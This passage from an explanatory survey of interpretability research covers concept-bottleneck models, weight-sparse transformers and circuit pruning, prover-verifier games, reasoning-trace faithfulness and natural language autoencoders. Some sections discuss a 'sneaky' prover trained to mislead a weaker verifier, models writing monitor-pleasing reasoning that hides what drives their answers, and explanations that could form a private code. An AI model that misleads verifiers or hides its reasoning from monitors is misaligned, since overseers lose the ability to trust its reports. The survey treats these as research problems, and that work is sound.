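- The independence loss penalises covariance between k̂ and û, so that the unknown concepts don't duplicate the known ones.

Atlas marks only the concepts it finds, so a missing label doesn't prove that a concept is absent. The concept loss still treats unlabelled concepts as absent, which trains the model to repeat the labelling network's omissions.

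The language-modelling loss could also encourage concept leakage. To limit this, Guide Labs used *teacher forcing*, replacing the predicted known concepts with the labelled ones before the model filled in the hidden tokens. It did this all the time at first and half the time later. In a shorter second stage called mid-training, it reduced the share to zero because the finished model has to work without labels, which meant that training ended without this protection against leakage.

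Teacher forcing seems to have given the concepts much of their meaning. In a test on a smaller model, Madsen and colleagues compared keeping it at 50% with reducing it to zero early on. Both versions had the same concept loss and performed equally well on language tasks. But when a judge rated from 1 to 5 how well each concept's vector matched its name, the version kept at 50% reached about 3.7, while the other stayed near 2.6. Rewarding correct activations was not enough to make the vectors equally meaningful. Making the model use the correct labels when predicting text also helped.

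### Five conditions for inherent interpretability

Madsen and colleagues call a model *inherently interpretable* for a given kind of explanation if its training ensures five things:

1. Nativeness: the variables in the explanation are part of the computation that produces the output.
2. Agreement: the explanation correctly predicts how an intervention will change the output.
3. Validity: training prepared the model for that kind of intervention.
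4. Interpretation: each variable's description says accurately what the variable encodes.
5. Coverage: the variables account for at least a specified share of the prediction, and the explanation reports the remainder.

The arithmetic guarantees the first two for one narrow kind of intervention, which is changing a concept's contribution to the final sum while keeping the other parts fixed. Removing "gardening" in the example lowers the logit for "soil" by exactly 2.4. (If the residual were recalculated afterwards, it would put the removed part straight back.)

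The guarantee doesn't cover how Guide Labs steers the model towards a concept. Steering adds the concept's vector to the hidden state at several layers, and later layers process the result in ways that can't be predicted from the sum.

Whether a test of the model is valid depends on what its training covered. Training constantly hides tokens, so hiding a word is a fair way to measure its importance. Guide Labs' method for attributing an output to input words moves gradually from the vector for a hidden token to the vector for the actual word, but training covered only the two ends of this path. The first stage of training didn't include steering either, and at that point steering worked poorly. Roughly a third of the rarer concepts never became active, however strongly the researchers steered towards them.

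Only measurement can establish interpretation and coverage. Madsen and colleagues point out that a variable called "sports" might also encode gender. The description would then be wrong, but the model would still meet the first three conditions, because the arithmetic would correctly predict the effect of changing the variable.

### The metrics

Four metrics track the model's interpretability. The values here are from the end of mid-training:

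| Metric | What it measures | Did training reward it? | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | Errors in predicting the labels of new text | Yes, it is a loss term | 0.002 |
| Independence loss | Covariance between known and unknown contributions | Yes, it is a loss term | 1.55 |
| Concept contribution | Share of the logit from known and unknown concepts together | Indirectly, through the reconstruction loss | 0.876 |
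| Known concept alignment | A judge's rating, from 1 to 5, of how well the tokens that a concept's vector favours match its name | Not directly, until mid-training | 3.77 |

The concept loss is an average over 33,732 concepts, nearly all of them absent from any given chunk. In tests of the labelling network, chunks received about eight labels each. A model that ignored the text and gave every concept a probability of 8 in 33,732 would have a loss of about 0.0022. A low concept loss that rounds to 0.002 is therefore weak evidence that the module detects concepts.

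The residual's share is about 12%, as measured by concept contribution. Madsen and colleagues don't say how the other 88% splits between known (labelled) and unknown concepts, and that split is the most important number missing from their report. A model could score close to 1 on concept contribution even if its known concepts contributed almost nothing, because the reconstruction loss trains the unknown concepts to capture whatever the known ones miss.

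The formula can also understate the residual's role because it adds absolute values. Suppose known concepts contribute +10 to a logit, unknown concepts −9 and the residual +1. Concept contribution is then 19/20, or 0.95, although the residual supplies half of the final logit of 2. Madsen and colleagues don't report how often contributions cancel like this.

Known concept alignment comes closest to an independent check. Before mid-training, no loss term specified which tokens a concept's vector should favour, and the score was already 3.73. Mid-training added a loss that rewards a concept for favouring tokens typical of text with that label when steering injects the concept. This is close to what the judge rates, so the later rise to 3.77 is weaker evidence. The judge is also the same Mistral model that named the concepts, which could bias its ratings in favour of its own names.

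The alignment score is reasonable evidence that many vectors have roughly the effect their names suggest. It can't rule out leakage, because it doesn't measure what makes a concept active. The other three metrics don't measure leakage either.

### The human study

Guide Labs also tested whether people recognise the concepts. For each of 100 concepts, the researchers listed words that were unusually common in text with that label, ranked by *lift*, which is a word's frequency in that text divided by its frequency overall. A word that makes up 2% of the words in gardening text but 0.1% of all words has a lift of 20.

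In the first phase, nine people saw only these words, suggested a name for the concept, and rated from 1 to 5 how clearly the words formed a concept. They gave 55% of the lists a 4 or 5 and 17% a 1 or 2. In the second phase, eight people rated how well different names fitted the words for 34 of the concepts, without knowing where each name came from:

| Source of the name | Average fit (1–5) |
|---|---|
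| Atlas | 3.98 |
| Another person in the first phase | 3.50 |
| A concept with a similar name | 2.72 |
| A nearby concept in a subject classification | 2.08 |

This is good evidence that Atlas gives sensible names to groups of texts, at least for the few concepts the study covers. However, the study used only words from the labelled text, not Steerling-8B's activations or vectors, so it shows that people understand the labels but not that the model's variables encode the same concepts. To show that, Madsen and colleagues rely mainly on the alignment judge. They argue that the study supports using such a judge because people could recognise concepts from this kind of word list.

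### Performance and scale

The concept module accounts for only 4% of Steerling-8B's parameters. On seven benchmarks, the model averages 51.6%, compared with 57.8% for six open models of similar size that used about 2 to 16 times as much computation. It beats two older models, LLaMA2 7B and DeepSeek 7B, but trails OLMo 2 7B, which used about four times as much computation, by nearly 16 points. The gap is wider after the model is trained to follow instructions. It then scores 33.6% on a different set of six benchmarks, compared with an average of 45.4% for five similar models.

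These models differ in many ways, including their training data, so comparing them doesn't isolate the module's effect on performance. To measure that effect, Madsen and colleagues trained smaller models with and without the module, using both diffusion and ordinary next-token prediction. They conclude that interpretability reduces performance by a small, fixed amount regardless of scale. In fact, loss fell slightly faster with computation in the models with the module. They attribute this to the module overburdening the smallest models, where it made up about 89% of the parameters.

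The result is encouraging, but the controlled comparison covers a limited range. The small models with the module span about a 30-fold range of training compute, and Steerling-8B used about 250 times as much as the largest of them. Steerling-8B also has no counterpart without the module. Its loss of 2.72 was close to the 2.61 predicted from the small models, which shows that models with the module scale predictably. The module's small effect on performance also depends on the residual, since forcing everything through concepts was clearly harmful.

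All four interpretability metrics improved with more computation in the small models. Extrapolating these trends predicted Steerling-8B's alignment fairly well (3.87 predicted, 3.77 measured) and slightly overestimated its concept contribution (0.915 predicted, 0.876 measured). But more training did not always help. The independence loss rose sharply late in the first stage, fell in mid-training, and then nearly doubled to 2.86 when Guide Labs trained the model to follow instructions.

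Whether detection improves with scale may depend on how it is measured. Ismail and colleagues measured it with AUC, the probability that the module gives a higher score to a text segment with a concept than to one without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 however rare the concept is, so AUC avoids the main problem with the concept loss. They found that AUC stayed flat as models grew.

### Do the concepts drive the model's decisions?

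In *simulus shortform*, the forum user simulus comments on *Steerling-8B* (2026), Guide Labs' announcement of the model's release. simulus worries that training activations to match labels could make the model look interpretable without the concepts having any causal effect on its decisions.

Madsen and colleagues give a partial reply in their report. Known concepts are terms in the sum that produces each logit, so changing one while holding the rest fixed changes the output. They define inherent interpretability only as a "targeted guarantee for specified attribution queries", which doesn't mean that people can understand every neuron or attention head.

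The reply is right about the final sum, but subtracting any vector from h, even a random one, changes the logits by a predictable amount. How h is computed matters more, and the 32 layers that compute it are as opaque as those of any other language model. By the time the module identifies a concept, those layers have already done most of the computation that determines the next token.

Most of the concepts in the library are topics, which probably can't explain many choices between similar tokens. When the model completes "8 + 9 =", a concept such as "addition" might favour numbers over words, but it is hard to see why it would favour 17 over 18. That preference would have to come from the unknown concepts, the residual, or extra information leaking through the known activations.

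Steering provides some causal evidence. Before mid-training, Madsen and colleagues steered the model towards 72 random concepts, and a judge rated the resulting text from 0 to 2:

| Method | Presence of the concept | Quality of the text |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.03 | 1.11 |
| Naming and describing the concept in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 |
| Steering | 1.07 | 0.97 |

Training had not yet rewarded steering, so this was an independent check, and it shows that many vectors push the text towards the concepts they are named after. Mid-training then rewarded the model for responding to steering, and the scores rose to 1.25 and 1.06. Both tests measure only the effect of adding a concept, so they don't show how much the model relies on its known concepts in ordinary use.

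A more direct test would be to remove the known concepts' combined contribution when the model predicts ordinary text, keep everything else fixed, and measure how much worse the predictions become. Removing random vectors of the same size would give a baseline. If both removals had similar effects, the critic would be largely right. Outside researchers could try this because the trained model is public. They can't easily retrain it with shuffled labels to see which scores would still look good, because Guide Labs did not release the training code.

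## Weight-sparse transformers: small circuits from mostly zero weights

Steerling-8B adds named concepts only near the end of the network. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) forced almost all of the model's weights to be zero, without labelling any concepts. Each neuron therefore has only a few connections, which they hoped would make the computation simple enough to trace from input to output.

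### Training with mostly zero weights

The layers of a transformer communicate through *residual channels*, the coordinates of a running state that every layer reads from and adds to. In an ordinary (*dense*) model, each neuron connects to all the channels. A neuron with few connections can't spread a concept over many channels, which discourages superposition.

After every training step, the procedure keeps the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. With a limit of two nonzero weights, a matrix containing 0.9, −0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 would become 0.9, −0.5, 0 and 0. The next step still computes updates for all four, so a zeroed weight can become nonzero again if its update is large enough. Training starts with a dense model and gradually lowers the limit, usually over the first half of the run. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 ends up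 nonzero. A milder rule keeps about a quarter of the activations at each node location.

The models use the usual next-token prediction loss. Most of them had eight layers and 2,048 residual channels, and they were trained on Python code generated by larger OpenAI models.

### Finding circuits by pruning

To test whether the computations had become simpler, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks, each a choice between two continuations of a piece of Python code. For each task they looked for the smallest circuit that could still do it. The *nodes* of a circuit are single neurons, single attention channels, and the points where a layer reads or writes one residual channel. Its *edges* are the nonzero weights between them. The search, called pruning, leaves the weights alone and works like this:

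1. Give every node an adjustable number, and keep the node only if its number is positive.
2. Freeze every other node at its average activation over the training data, which is known as *mean ablation*.
3. Adjust the numbers to minimise the error on the task plus a penalty on the number of nodes kept.
4. Take the smallest circuit that reaches a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.

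At any given task loss, the circuits in a sparse model had roughly one-sixteenth as many edges as those in a dense model that predicted code about equally well. The circuits also seemed necessary, because removing only them severely hurt performance on the tasks. Making a model wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improved its predictions and made its circuits smaller.

Some of the drop in edges may follow from how they are counted. If ten nodes feed into ten others, a dense network has 100 edges between them and a network with one nonzero weight in ten has about 10, but both have 20 nodes to understand. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) found this effect in vision transformers with 70% or 90% of their weights removed after training. Their circuits for recognising 100 kinds of image had about a third and a ninth as many weights as the original model's, but slightly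 more nodes.

Training with sparse weights could work better than removing weights afterwards, because the network can reorganise as connections disappear. Drori (2026), *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, provides some evidence for this in a partial replication on small models trained on simple stories. Drori counted nodes and still found smaller circuits in the sparse models on two of three tasks, with a weaker and less consistent reduction on the third.

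Gao and colleagues call circuit size only a proxy for interpretability, and another measure they tried sometimes got worse as circuits shrank. A node is easier to explain if only whether it is on or off matters, not how strongly it is active, so they replaced the activations in each circuit with two-valued switches and measured how much performance dropped. In models of a fixed total size, allowing fewer nonzero weights made circuits smaller but generally made this drop larger, although the results were noisy.

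### Closing a string

The researchers interpreted three circuits by hand, spending about a day on each. They chose tasks whose circuits looked simple, so these three circuits are probably not typical.

The clearest circuit closes strings. A Python string must close with the same type of quote, single or double, that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges and relies on one attention head. A head gives each position in the text a *query*, a *key* and a *value*. It multiplies the current position's query by the key of each position it has access to, turns the results into weights with a softmax, and outputs the weighted average of the values.

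First, two neurons in the earliest feedforward layer process the opening quote. One is active on either kind of quote, and the other is positive on double quotes and negative on single ones. A head in a later layer uses the first neuron as its key and the second as its value. These invented numbers show how it would process `print("hello` with a query of 1:

| Token | Key | Value | Attention weight |
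|---|---|---|---|
| `print` | 0 | 0 | 0.007 |
| `("` | 5 | 1 | 0.987 |
| `hello` | 0 | 0 | 0.007 |

The output is about 0.99, which favours a closing double quote. If the string had opened with a single quote, the value would be −1 and the output about −0.99, favouring a single quote.

Gao and colleagues say they are confident that this is how the model closes strings in the task. The circuit's four main components have only 41 edges to the rest of the network, 9 of which are in the circuit, so a person could plausibly check what else they do. Some but not all of the nodes had exactly one meaning across all the training data.

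### A prediction about brackets

The second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, depending on whether it is nested inside another list. One attention channel detects opening brackets. A head that attends almost equally to every position averages this signal over the text so far and writes the result to a residual channel as an estimate of nesting depth. A second head favours two closing brackets if the estimate exceeds a threshold.

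An average is a poor way to count, because it also depends on the length of the text. Suppose the threshold is 0.15:

| Text so far | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Brackets predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | One (right) |
| Nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | Two (right) |
| Longer nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | One (wrong) |
| Flat list after a comment with a stray bracket | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | Two (wrong) |

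Gao and colleagues tested for both predicted mistakes, and the model made them. The full model failed on long lists, not just the pruned circuit, and the failure closely followed the activation of the depth channel. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists.

This is much better evidence than the circuit's small size. Pruning searched for a small set of nodes that gives the right answers on the task, so finding one is not very surprising, and many different mechanisms could give those answers. But the search did not select for failure on long lists. If the model had kept a running count, adding one for each opening bracket and subtracting one for each closing bracket, length should not have mattered. The stray bracket is weaker evidence because it could also make a running count wrong.

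Small models might also struggle with long lists for some unrelated reason, so the link to the depth channel matters. For the dense models, Gao and colleagues report the failure but no traced circuit, so the failure suggests but doesn't prove that those models average in the same way.

Even this circuit was less tidy than the description suggests. Gao and colleagues removed some redundant parts by hand and rescaled two activations to compensate, an operation they warn can hide superposition. The main channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and they doubt that anyone could have traced the circuit without examples of the task.

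They explained the third circuit only partly. It recalls whether a variable called `current` is a set or a string. One head copies the variable's name to the place where the code first defines it, and a later head uses the name to find that place and retrieve the type.

### Are the pruned circuits faithful?

A circuit is *faithful* if it correctly describes what the full model does. Drori found several ways that pruned circuits can be small and readable without being faithful. Drori used a pruning method similar to OpenAI's, but set removed nodes to zero rather than to their average because this usually gave smaller circuits.

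Drori tested pruning on a nonsense task as a null baseline. In the original task, the model completes sentences such as "when mia was at the park" with "she" or "he". Drori changed the correct answers to "when" for female names and "is" for male names, a pattern the model had no reason to learn. Pruning still found circuits of about 30 nodes that were over 95% accurate. The original task needed only about 10 nodes, so circuit size did distinguish the two. But someone who didn't know the task was nonsense could easily mistake a 30-node circuit for a discovery.

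Pruning can create such behaviour by selectively removing nodes. Suppose three nodes contribute +3, −2 and −1 to the score for "when". These cancel, so the full model has no preference for that word, but removing the two negative nodes leaves a strong preference for it. Pruning also shrinks the activations overall, and the model's normalisation step then amplifies what remains. When Drori held the normalisation at its original scale, the circuits became much larger.

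Pruning also changed the meaning of some nodes. One node was positive on male names in the full model but negative on female names in the pruned model. In another circuit, a head that normally attends strongly to the person's name attended equally to every word.

Drori's last test resembles the one that the bracket circuit passed. It uses sentences like "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". The pronoun refers to the first person, so the right rule is to match the gender of the first name. A wrong rule, choosing the gender opposite to that of the second name, gives the same answers when the two people differ in gender. Drori pruned using only sentences in which they differ, then tested on sentences in which both people have the same gender.

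On these, the full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81%, so it can't have been relying on the wrong rule. Drori ran the pruning 100 times, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of those circuits gave the right pronoun a probability close to zero, so they had implemented the wrong rule. A researcher who saw only the original sentences would have found the circuit convincing.

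Drori concludes that the pruning algorithm is flawed, and says the results are little evidence about whether sparse training itself is promising. Mean ablation might also have given more faithful circuits, although it needed around 100 nodes for the simple pronoun task. Gao and colleagues argue that mean ablation is unlikely to make a model look more interpretable than it is. They concede that their circuits don't meet a stricter standard, *causal scrubbing*, which requires the result to stay the same when nodes declared irrelevant take any of their normal values, and when values that supposedly mean the same thing are swapped.

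A commenter on Drori's post suggests a stricter form of pruning. A second optimisation would choose which nodes outside the circuit to remove to maximise the error, instead of always removing all of them. A circuit that depended on a convenient cancellation would then fail. Drori would like to see whether sparse models still have smaller circuits under a better method of this kind. Until someone checks, the 16-fold figure is stronger evidence about what pruning can find than about how the models work.

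### Explaining single weights

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, study individual weights without pruning or hand-picked tasks. They set one weight to zero, find the places in a large body of text where the model's predictions change most, and ask a language model to write short rules for when the weight matters, such as "the current word is *import* or *from*".

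To test a rule, they restore the weight only where the rule applies, and then only where it doesn't:

recovery = 1 − (loss with the weight restored where the rule applies − normal loss) / (loss without the weight − normal loss)

The *inverse* is the same quantity with the weight restored only where the rule does not apply. Suppose removing a weight raises the loss from 2.000 to 2.010. Restoring it only where the rule applies lowers the loss to 2.001, so recovery is 0.9. Restoring it everywhere else instead lowers the loss only to 2.009, so the inverse is 0.1. A rule passes if recovery is at least 0.75, the inverse is at most 0.25, and the rule applies to no more than half of the text.

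The strictest version of the test requires the rule to hold up reliably across ten new samples of text:

| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M (dense) | 0.4% |

This is a fairly strong independent check because it uses the full model and tests each rule on text that wasn't used to write it. The gap between sparse and dense models appeared with each of the four language models used to write the rules, although the percentages varied a lot.

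Still, about 85% of the nonzero weights in the best model failed. The rules also describe when a weight matters, not what it computes. Most refer to one token or its immediate neighbours, and none could express something like "inside an open string", so some of the weights that failed may have a simple role that the method can't describe.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim suggest that developers could train models to increase the share of interpretable weights. But such training might just favour weights that respond to single tokens, which are the easiest to describe in this way.

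### From sparse models to dense ones

Sparse models would be more useful if they helped explain the dense models that people use. Gao and colleagues mention the hypothesis that a dense model approximates a much larger sparse network. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2026) gives it mixed support. The researchers expanded a one-layer model with 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million direct connections between tokens, positions, learned features and outputs. Many of these connections were by-products of superposition. For example, the largest connection from the token "IN" to the output favoured "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data.

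Removing the 70% of connections with the least effect raised the loss by 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by 0.1. The remaining 15% would still be about 50 million connections, around 17 times the original number of parameters. The researchers think a better set of features might reduce the number further.

Gao and colleagues tried to link sparse and dense models by training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one and adding *bridges*, small learned maps that translate activations between the two at every layer. The training losses reward accurate translation. They also reward matching the dense model's predictions when one model does the first part of the computation and the other finishes it.

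The researchers then changed the sparse model's channel for the type of quote from "double" to "single" and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quote. A similar edit, meant to make a line of code end in a colon, had a smaller effect. Training had not rewarded these edits, so they are a real test of the bridges. However, they cover only two hand-picked nodes.

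In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) approximate a dense model's weight matrix W by the product of two sparse matrices, A and B, instead of training a new model. Each coordinate between A and B becomes a unit that reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. When the replacements predicted text about equally well, circuits made of these units generally needed fewer edges than those from other methods. The researchers ranked units by their estimated effect on the task instead of searching for the best combination, which probably left fewer opportunities for the convenient cancellations that Drori found.

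The method works on much larger models than sparse training has reached, including Qwen3.5-27B, which has 27 billion parameters. But Yan and colleagues replaced only one matrix in that model. They replaced all the attention and feedforward matrices only in GPT-2 Small, and doing so required some further training.

### Cost and scale

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Graphics processors are fast at multiplying large, regular blocks of numbers, and weights scattered among zeros don't form such blocks. Gao and colleagues expect better software to narrow the gap but not close it, and they think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable dense ones.

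Gao and colleagues also could not scale beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable, and a year later Barez and colleagues still describe this as challenging. Longer training improved the models' predictions but generally made their circuits larger. OpenAI concedes in *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) that large parts of the computation remain unexplained even in the existing models.

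Sparse activations may be an alternative to sparse weights that takes less compute. In *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026), only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each feedforward layer can be active at a time. A judge rated these neurons 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.61 for those of a dense model with the same loss. However, the sparse model has only five layers and was trained on simple children's stories.

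Gao and colleagues hope to build a series of sparse models up to GPT-3's level (OpenAI's 2020 model) and to look for patterns that also occur in larger dense models. They also propose using bridges to study narrow but important behaviours, such as deception or refusing a request. They acknowledge that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description, in which case even a perfectly faithful circuit could be too large for anyone to understand.

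## Training text to be checkable: prover-verifier games and written reasoning

Researchers can train a model to write text that is easier to follow, instead of making its internals easier to read. Many language models write a *chain of thought*, a series of reasoning steps, before they answer a question. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family to write solutions that a much weaker model could check, then tested whether people could check them too.

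### A game with two kinds of prover

The method borrows an idea from computer science, the interactive proof, in which a powerful but untrusted *prover* tries to convince a weaker *verifier*. Kirchner and colleagues call a prover's solutions checkable if two conditions hold:

- Completeness: the prover's solutions are correct, and the verifier accepts them.
- Soundness: the verifier rejects every incorrect solution, including those from a similar prover that tries to mislead it.

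The task was grade-school maths with known answers. The prover had used roughly 1,000 times as much computation in its initial training as the verifier, and a prompt told it to be either "helpful" or "sneaky". Each round of training had two phases, and both models started each round from their original weights:

1. The verifier learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. Its examples include solutions from the provers of earlier rounds, so a trick that fooled one verifier becomes training data for the next.
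2. The prover practises both roles against the new verifier, using reinforcement learning.

If a correct solution scores V₁ and an incorrect one V₂, the main part of the verifier's loss is −log σ(V₁ − V₂), where σ is the sigmoid function. This is 0.69 when the scores are equal and 0.13 when the correct solution leads by 2. The prover's reward depends on d, the amount by which a solution's score exceeds the average for a batch of solutions to the same problem:

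| Solution | Reward in the helpful role | Reward in the sneaky role |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, with an above-average score | +d | −d |
| Incorrect, with an above-average score | −d | +d |
| Any other | −1 | −1 |

The last row prioritizes being convincing over being correct. A helpful prover loses 1 for a correct solution that scores below average, but only 0.5 for a wrong one that scores 0.5 above average. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that put correctness first, but with that reward the verifier did not consistently become harder to fool.

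OpenAI's summary of the work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), gives an example of a sneaky solution. In the problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. The sneaky prover calculated Shawna's age as 3 × 5 = 15, then correctly multiplied by 5 to get 75.

### What people could check in 45 seconds

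Kirchner and colleagues collected 15,983 judgements from 75 contractors, who had 45 seconds per solution to decide whether it was correct. These judgements were an independent check because training had rewarded correct answers and the small verifier's scores, not human judgements.

The comparison included a prover that they had rewarded only for correct answers. Its solutions grew longer, often solved the same problem in several ways, and later became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still right. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put its accuracy at 80%, against 60% for the prover trained with the game. According to OpenAI, the game kept half of the gain in accuracy, which implies that the starting model solved about 40%:

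| Model | Problems solved | Errors by human checkers |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | About 40% | Baseline |
| Trained only for correct answers | About 80% | Nearly twice the baseline |
| Helpful prover after the game | About 60% | About the same as the baseline |

So the game preserved legibility while the model improved, but it sacrificed about 20 points of accuracy, which Kirchner and colleagues call a *legibility tax*. It is encouraging that the benefit carried over from a small model to people, though they tested this on only one fairly easy kind of problem. The method also needs a verifier of suitable size. Training became unstable when the verifier had 10,000 times less computation than the prover, and a verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust.

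People also caught fewer of the sneaky prover's mistakes in later rounds. The evidence for this is weaker because it comes from a pilot study in which ten people saw the rounds in order over a month, so fatigue may explain the decline.

Kirchner and colleagues suggested avoiding the tax by having one model solve the problem and another rewrite the solution. Kim and Lee tried this with small models. They trained a solver for accuracy, then trained a translator to turn its solutions into text that convinces a verifier, with a penalty for changing the answer. The solver got 57.0% of problems right and the translated solutions 56.9%, while a prover trained with the ordinary game got only 22.3%. The ordinary prover may have scored lower partly because it had to write its proof without reasoning first. Kim and Lee did not test the translations on people, so they showed that translation preserved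 accuracy but not that it made the solutions easier for a person to check.

The theoretical guarantees are limited. Kirchner and colleagues prove that a perfect equilibrium of their game gives completeness and soundness, but the proof allows the prover to be any function, and nothing guarantees that training reaches an equilibrium. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2025) also finds theoretical limitations in the protocol that Kirchner and colleagues used. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a human verifier may carry out even a prescribed check wrongly.

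### Readable, checkable and faithful text

Text can be easy to read without giving anyone a way to check its conclusion. And text that proves its conclusion may still say nothing true about how the model reached it. Suppose a user asks whether 8,633 is a prime number and adds, "I don't think it is." The model says it isn't, only because the user suggested so. It could give any of these explanations:

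| Explanation | Easy to read? | Can a reader check the answer? | Does it report why the model gave the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Most numbers of this size aren't prime." | Yes | No | No |
| "89 × 97 = 8,633." | Yes | Yes | No |
| "You suggested it wasn't, and I went along with you." | Yes | No | Yes |

The second explanation is a complete proof. But someone who took it as a report of the model's reasoning would wrongly expect the model to give the same answer whatever the user had suggested.

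Prover-verifier games aim at legibility. Kirchner and colleagues say explicitly that legibility in their sense does not depend on how the prover reasoned, and that a model can have legibility without explainability or the reverse. Kim and Lee call their translator "faithful", but they mean only that it keeps the solver's answer. The translator's reward does not depend on the solver's steps, so the translator could replace them with a neater argument that the solver never used.

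A checkable proof may be all anyone needs for a maths problem. It is much less help in finding out whether a model has a hidden motive, because a model with a bad motive can still give a valid argument.

### Reasoning traces after reinforcement learning

Developers usually train reasoning models with reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) examines how this affects the written reasoning, or *trace*. The researchers measure causal importance by cutting the trace off at different points and checking how much the model's predicted answer changes. If it barely changes, the model did not need the missing steps. They measure verifiability by whether the trace leads an outside verifier to the same answer. They conclude that rewarding correct answers is not enough to ensure either property, and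 suspect that models can solve some of the tasks without any written reasoning.

In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) measured how useful reasoning traces are to weaker models. They collected about 84,000 traces from 12 open models, cut off each correct trace at different points, and recorded whether a small model could finish the problem from there. A trace's *transfer utility* is the small model's success rate averaged over the cut-off points.

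More accurate models tended to have slightly less useful traces, with a correlation of −0.39. The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, solved 81% of the problems but ranked 11th out of 12 on transfer utility. Kimi-K2-Thinking was one clear exception, with the third-highest accuracy and the most useful traces. Short traces were not necessarily useful either. Gemma-3-12B wrote the shortest traces but ranked seventh, perhaps because a concise trace can skip steps that a weaker model needs.

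These models differ in much more than their reinforcement learning, so the correlation doesn't show that such training made the traces worse. Kirchner and colleagues' correctness-only prover is better evidence of that, because they tested the same model before and after training. Transfer utility also doesn't measure faithfulness, since a trace could be excellent for teaching a method that the model did not use.

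Researchers often test faithfulness by adding a hint to the prompt and checking whether the reasoning trace mentions it when it affects the answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews this work. One study found reasoning models substantially more faithful than ordinary ones, but it tested only hints about what the user believes. Another, by Cornish and Rogers, tested the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles and found that it acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. Faithfulness measured with one kind of hint may therefore be a poor predictor of faithfulness with another.

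Rewarding traces that please a monitor could make this worse, because a model may learn to write acceptable reasoning without changing what it does.

### Translating activations into text

Another approach is to train a separate model to describe the first model's activations. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic introduced one such method, the *natural language autoencoder* (NLA), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. An NLA rewrites an activation as a few short paragraphs of English, whereas a sparse autoencoder produces latents that someone then has to interpret.

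It consists of two modified copies of the language model under study:

- The *verbaliser* receives an activation h in the place where a word's vector would normally go, and writes an explanation z.
- The *reconstructor* reads only z and produces a vector ĥ, its estimate of the original activation.

Training minimises the average of ‖h − ĥ‖². The reconstructor is trained by regression and the verbaliser by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for explanations that let the reconstructor rebuild the activation more accurately. For three of Anthropic's Claude models, the trained autoencoders accounted for 60–80% of the variance in the activations.

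This objective doesn't require the explanation to be readable or to mean what it seems to mean. Suppose the verbaliser wrote "mouse" wherever it now writes "rabbit", and vice versa, and the reconstructor learned to swap the words back. The reconstructed activations would be exactly the same, but a human reader would be misled. The same is true of any reversible code. Disentangling autoencoders had a similar problem, because the true factors and a rotated version of them scored equally well on their objective.

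Ordinary language, which both copies can already process, provides the missing inductive bias. Before reinforcement learning, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained both copies on summaries that Claude had written of the text leading up to each activation. This *warm start* alone accounted for 30–40% of the variance. During reinforcement learning, a KL penalty discouraged the verbaliser from moving far from the style of these summaries. In early experiments without the warm start, some runs produced garbled text even as reconstruction improved.

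So the prior fixes what the words mean, and reconstruction influences which words the verbaliser chooses. However, Claude wrote the summaries in response to a prompt to describe what a language model "must be 'thinking about'" at that point, so an explanation that sounds like a report of thoughts may partly reflect Claude's guesses about how models think.

The words seem to have kept their ordinary meanings. If the two copies had developed a private code, rewording an explanation should have ruined the reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased explanations, shuffled their points and translated them into French, and reconstruction got only slightly worse. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, found the same for another autoencoder, where paraphrasing an explanation moved the reconstruction only 2.1% as far as replacing it with the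 explanation of a different activation.

Editing an explanation can also change what the model does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", and the explanation suggested that the model planned to rhyme it with "rabbit". They changed the rabbit-related words in the explanation to mouse-related ones, reconstructed an activation from each version, and added the difference to the model's activation. The model then switched to the mouse rhyme about half the time. Training had not rewarded this effect, so the result is good evidence that the explanation's words correspond to something the model uses.

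### Identifying an activation and describing it truthfully

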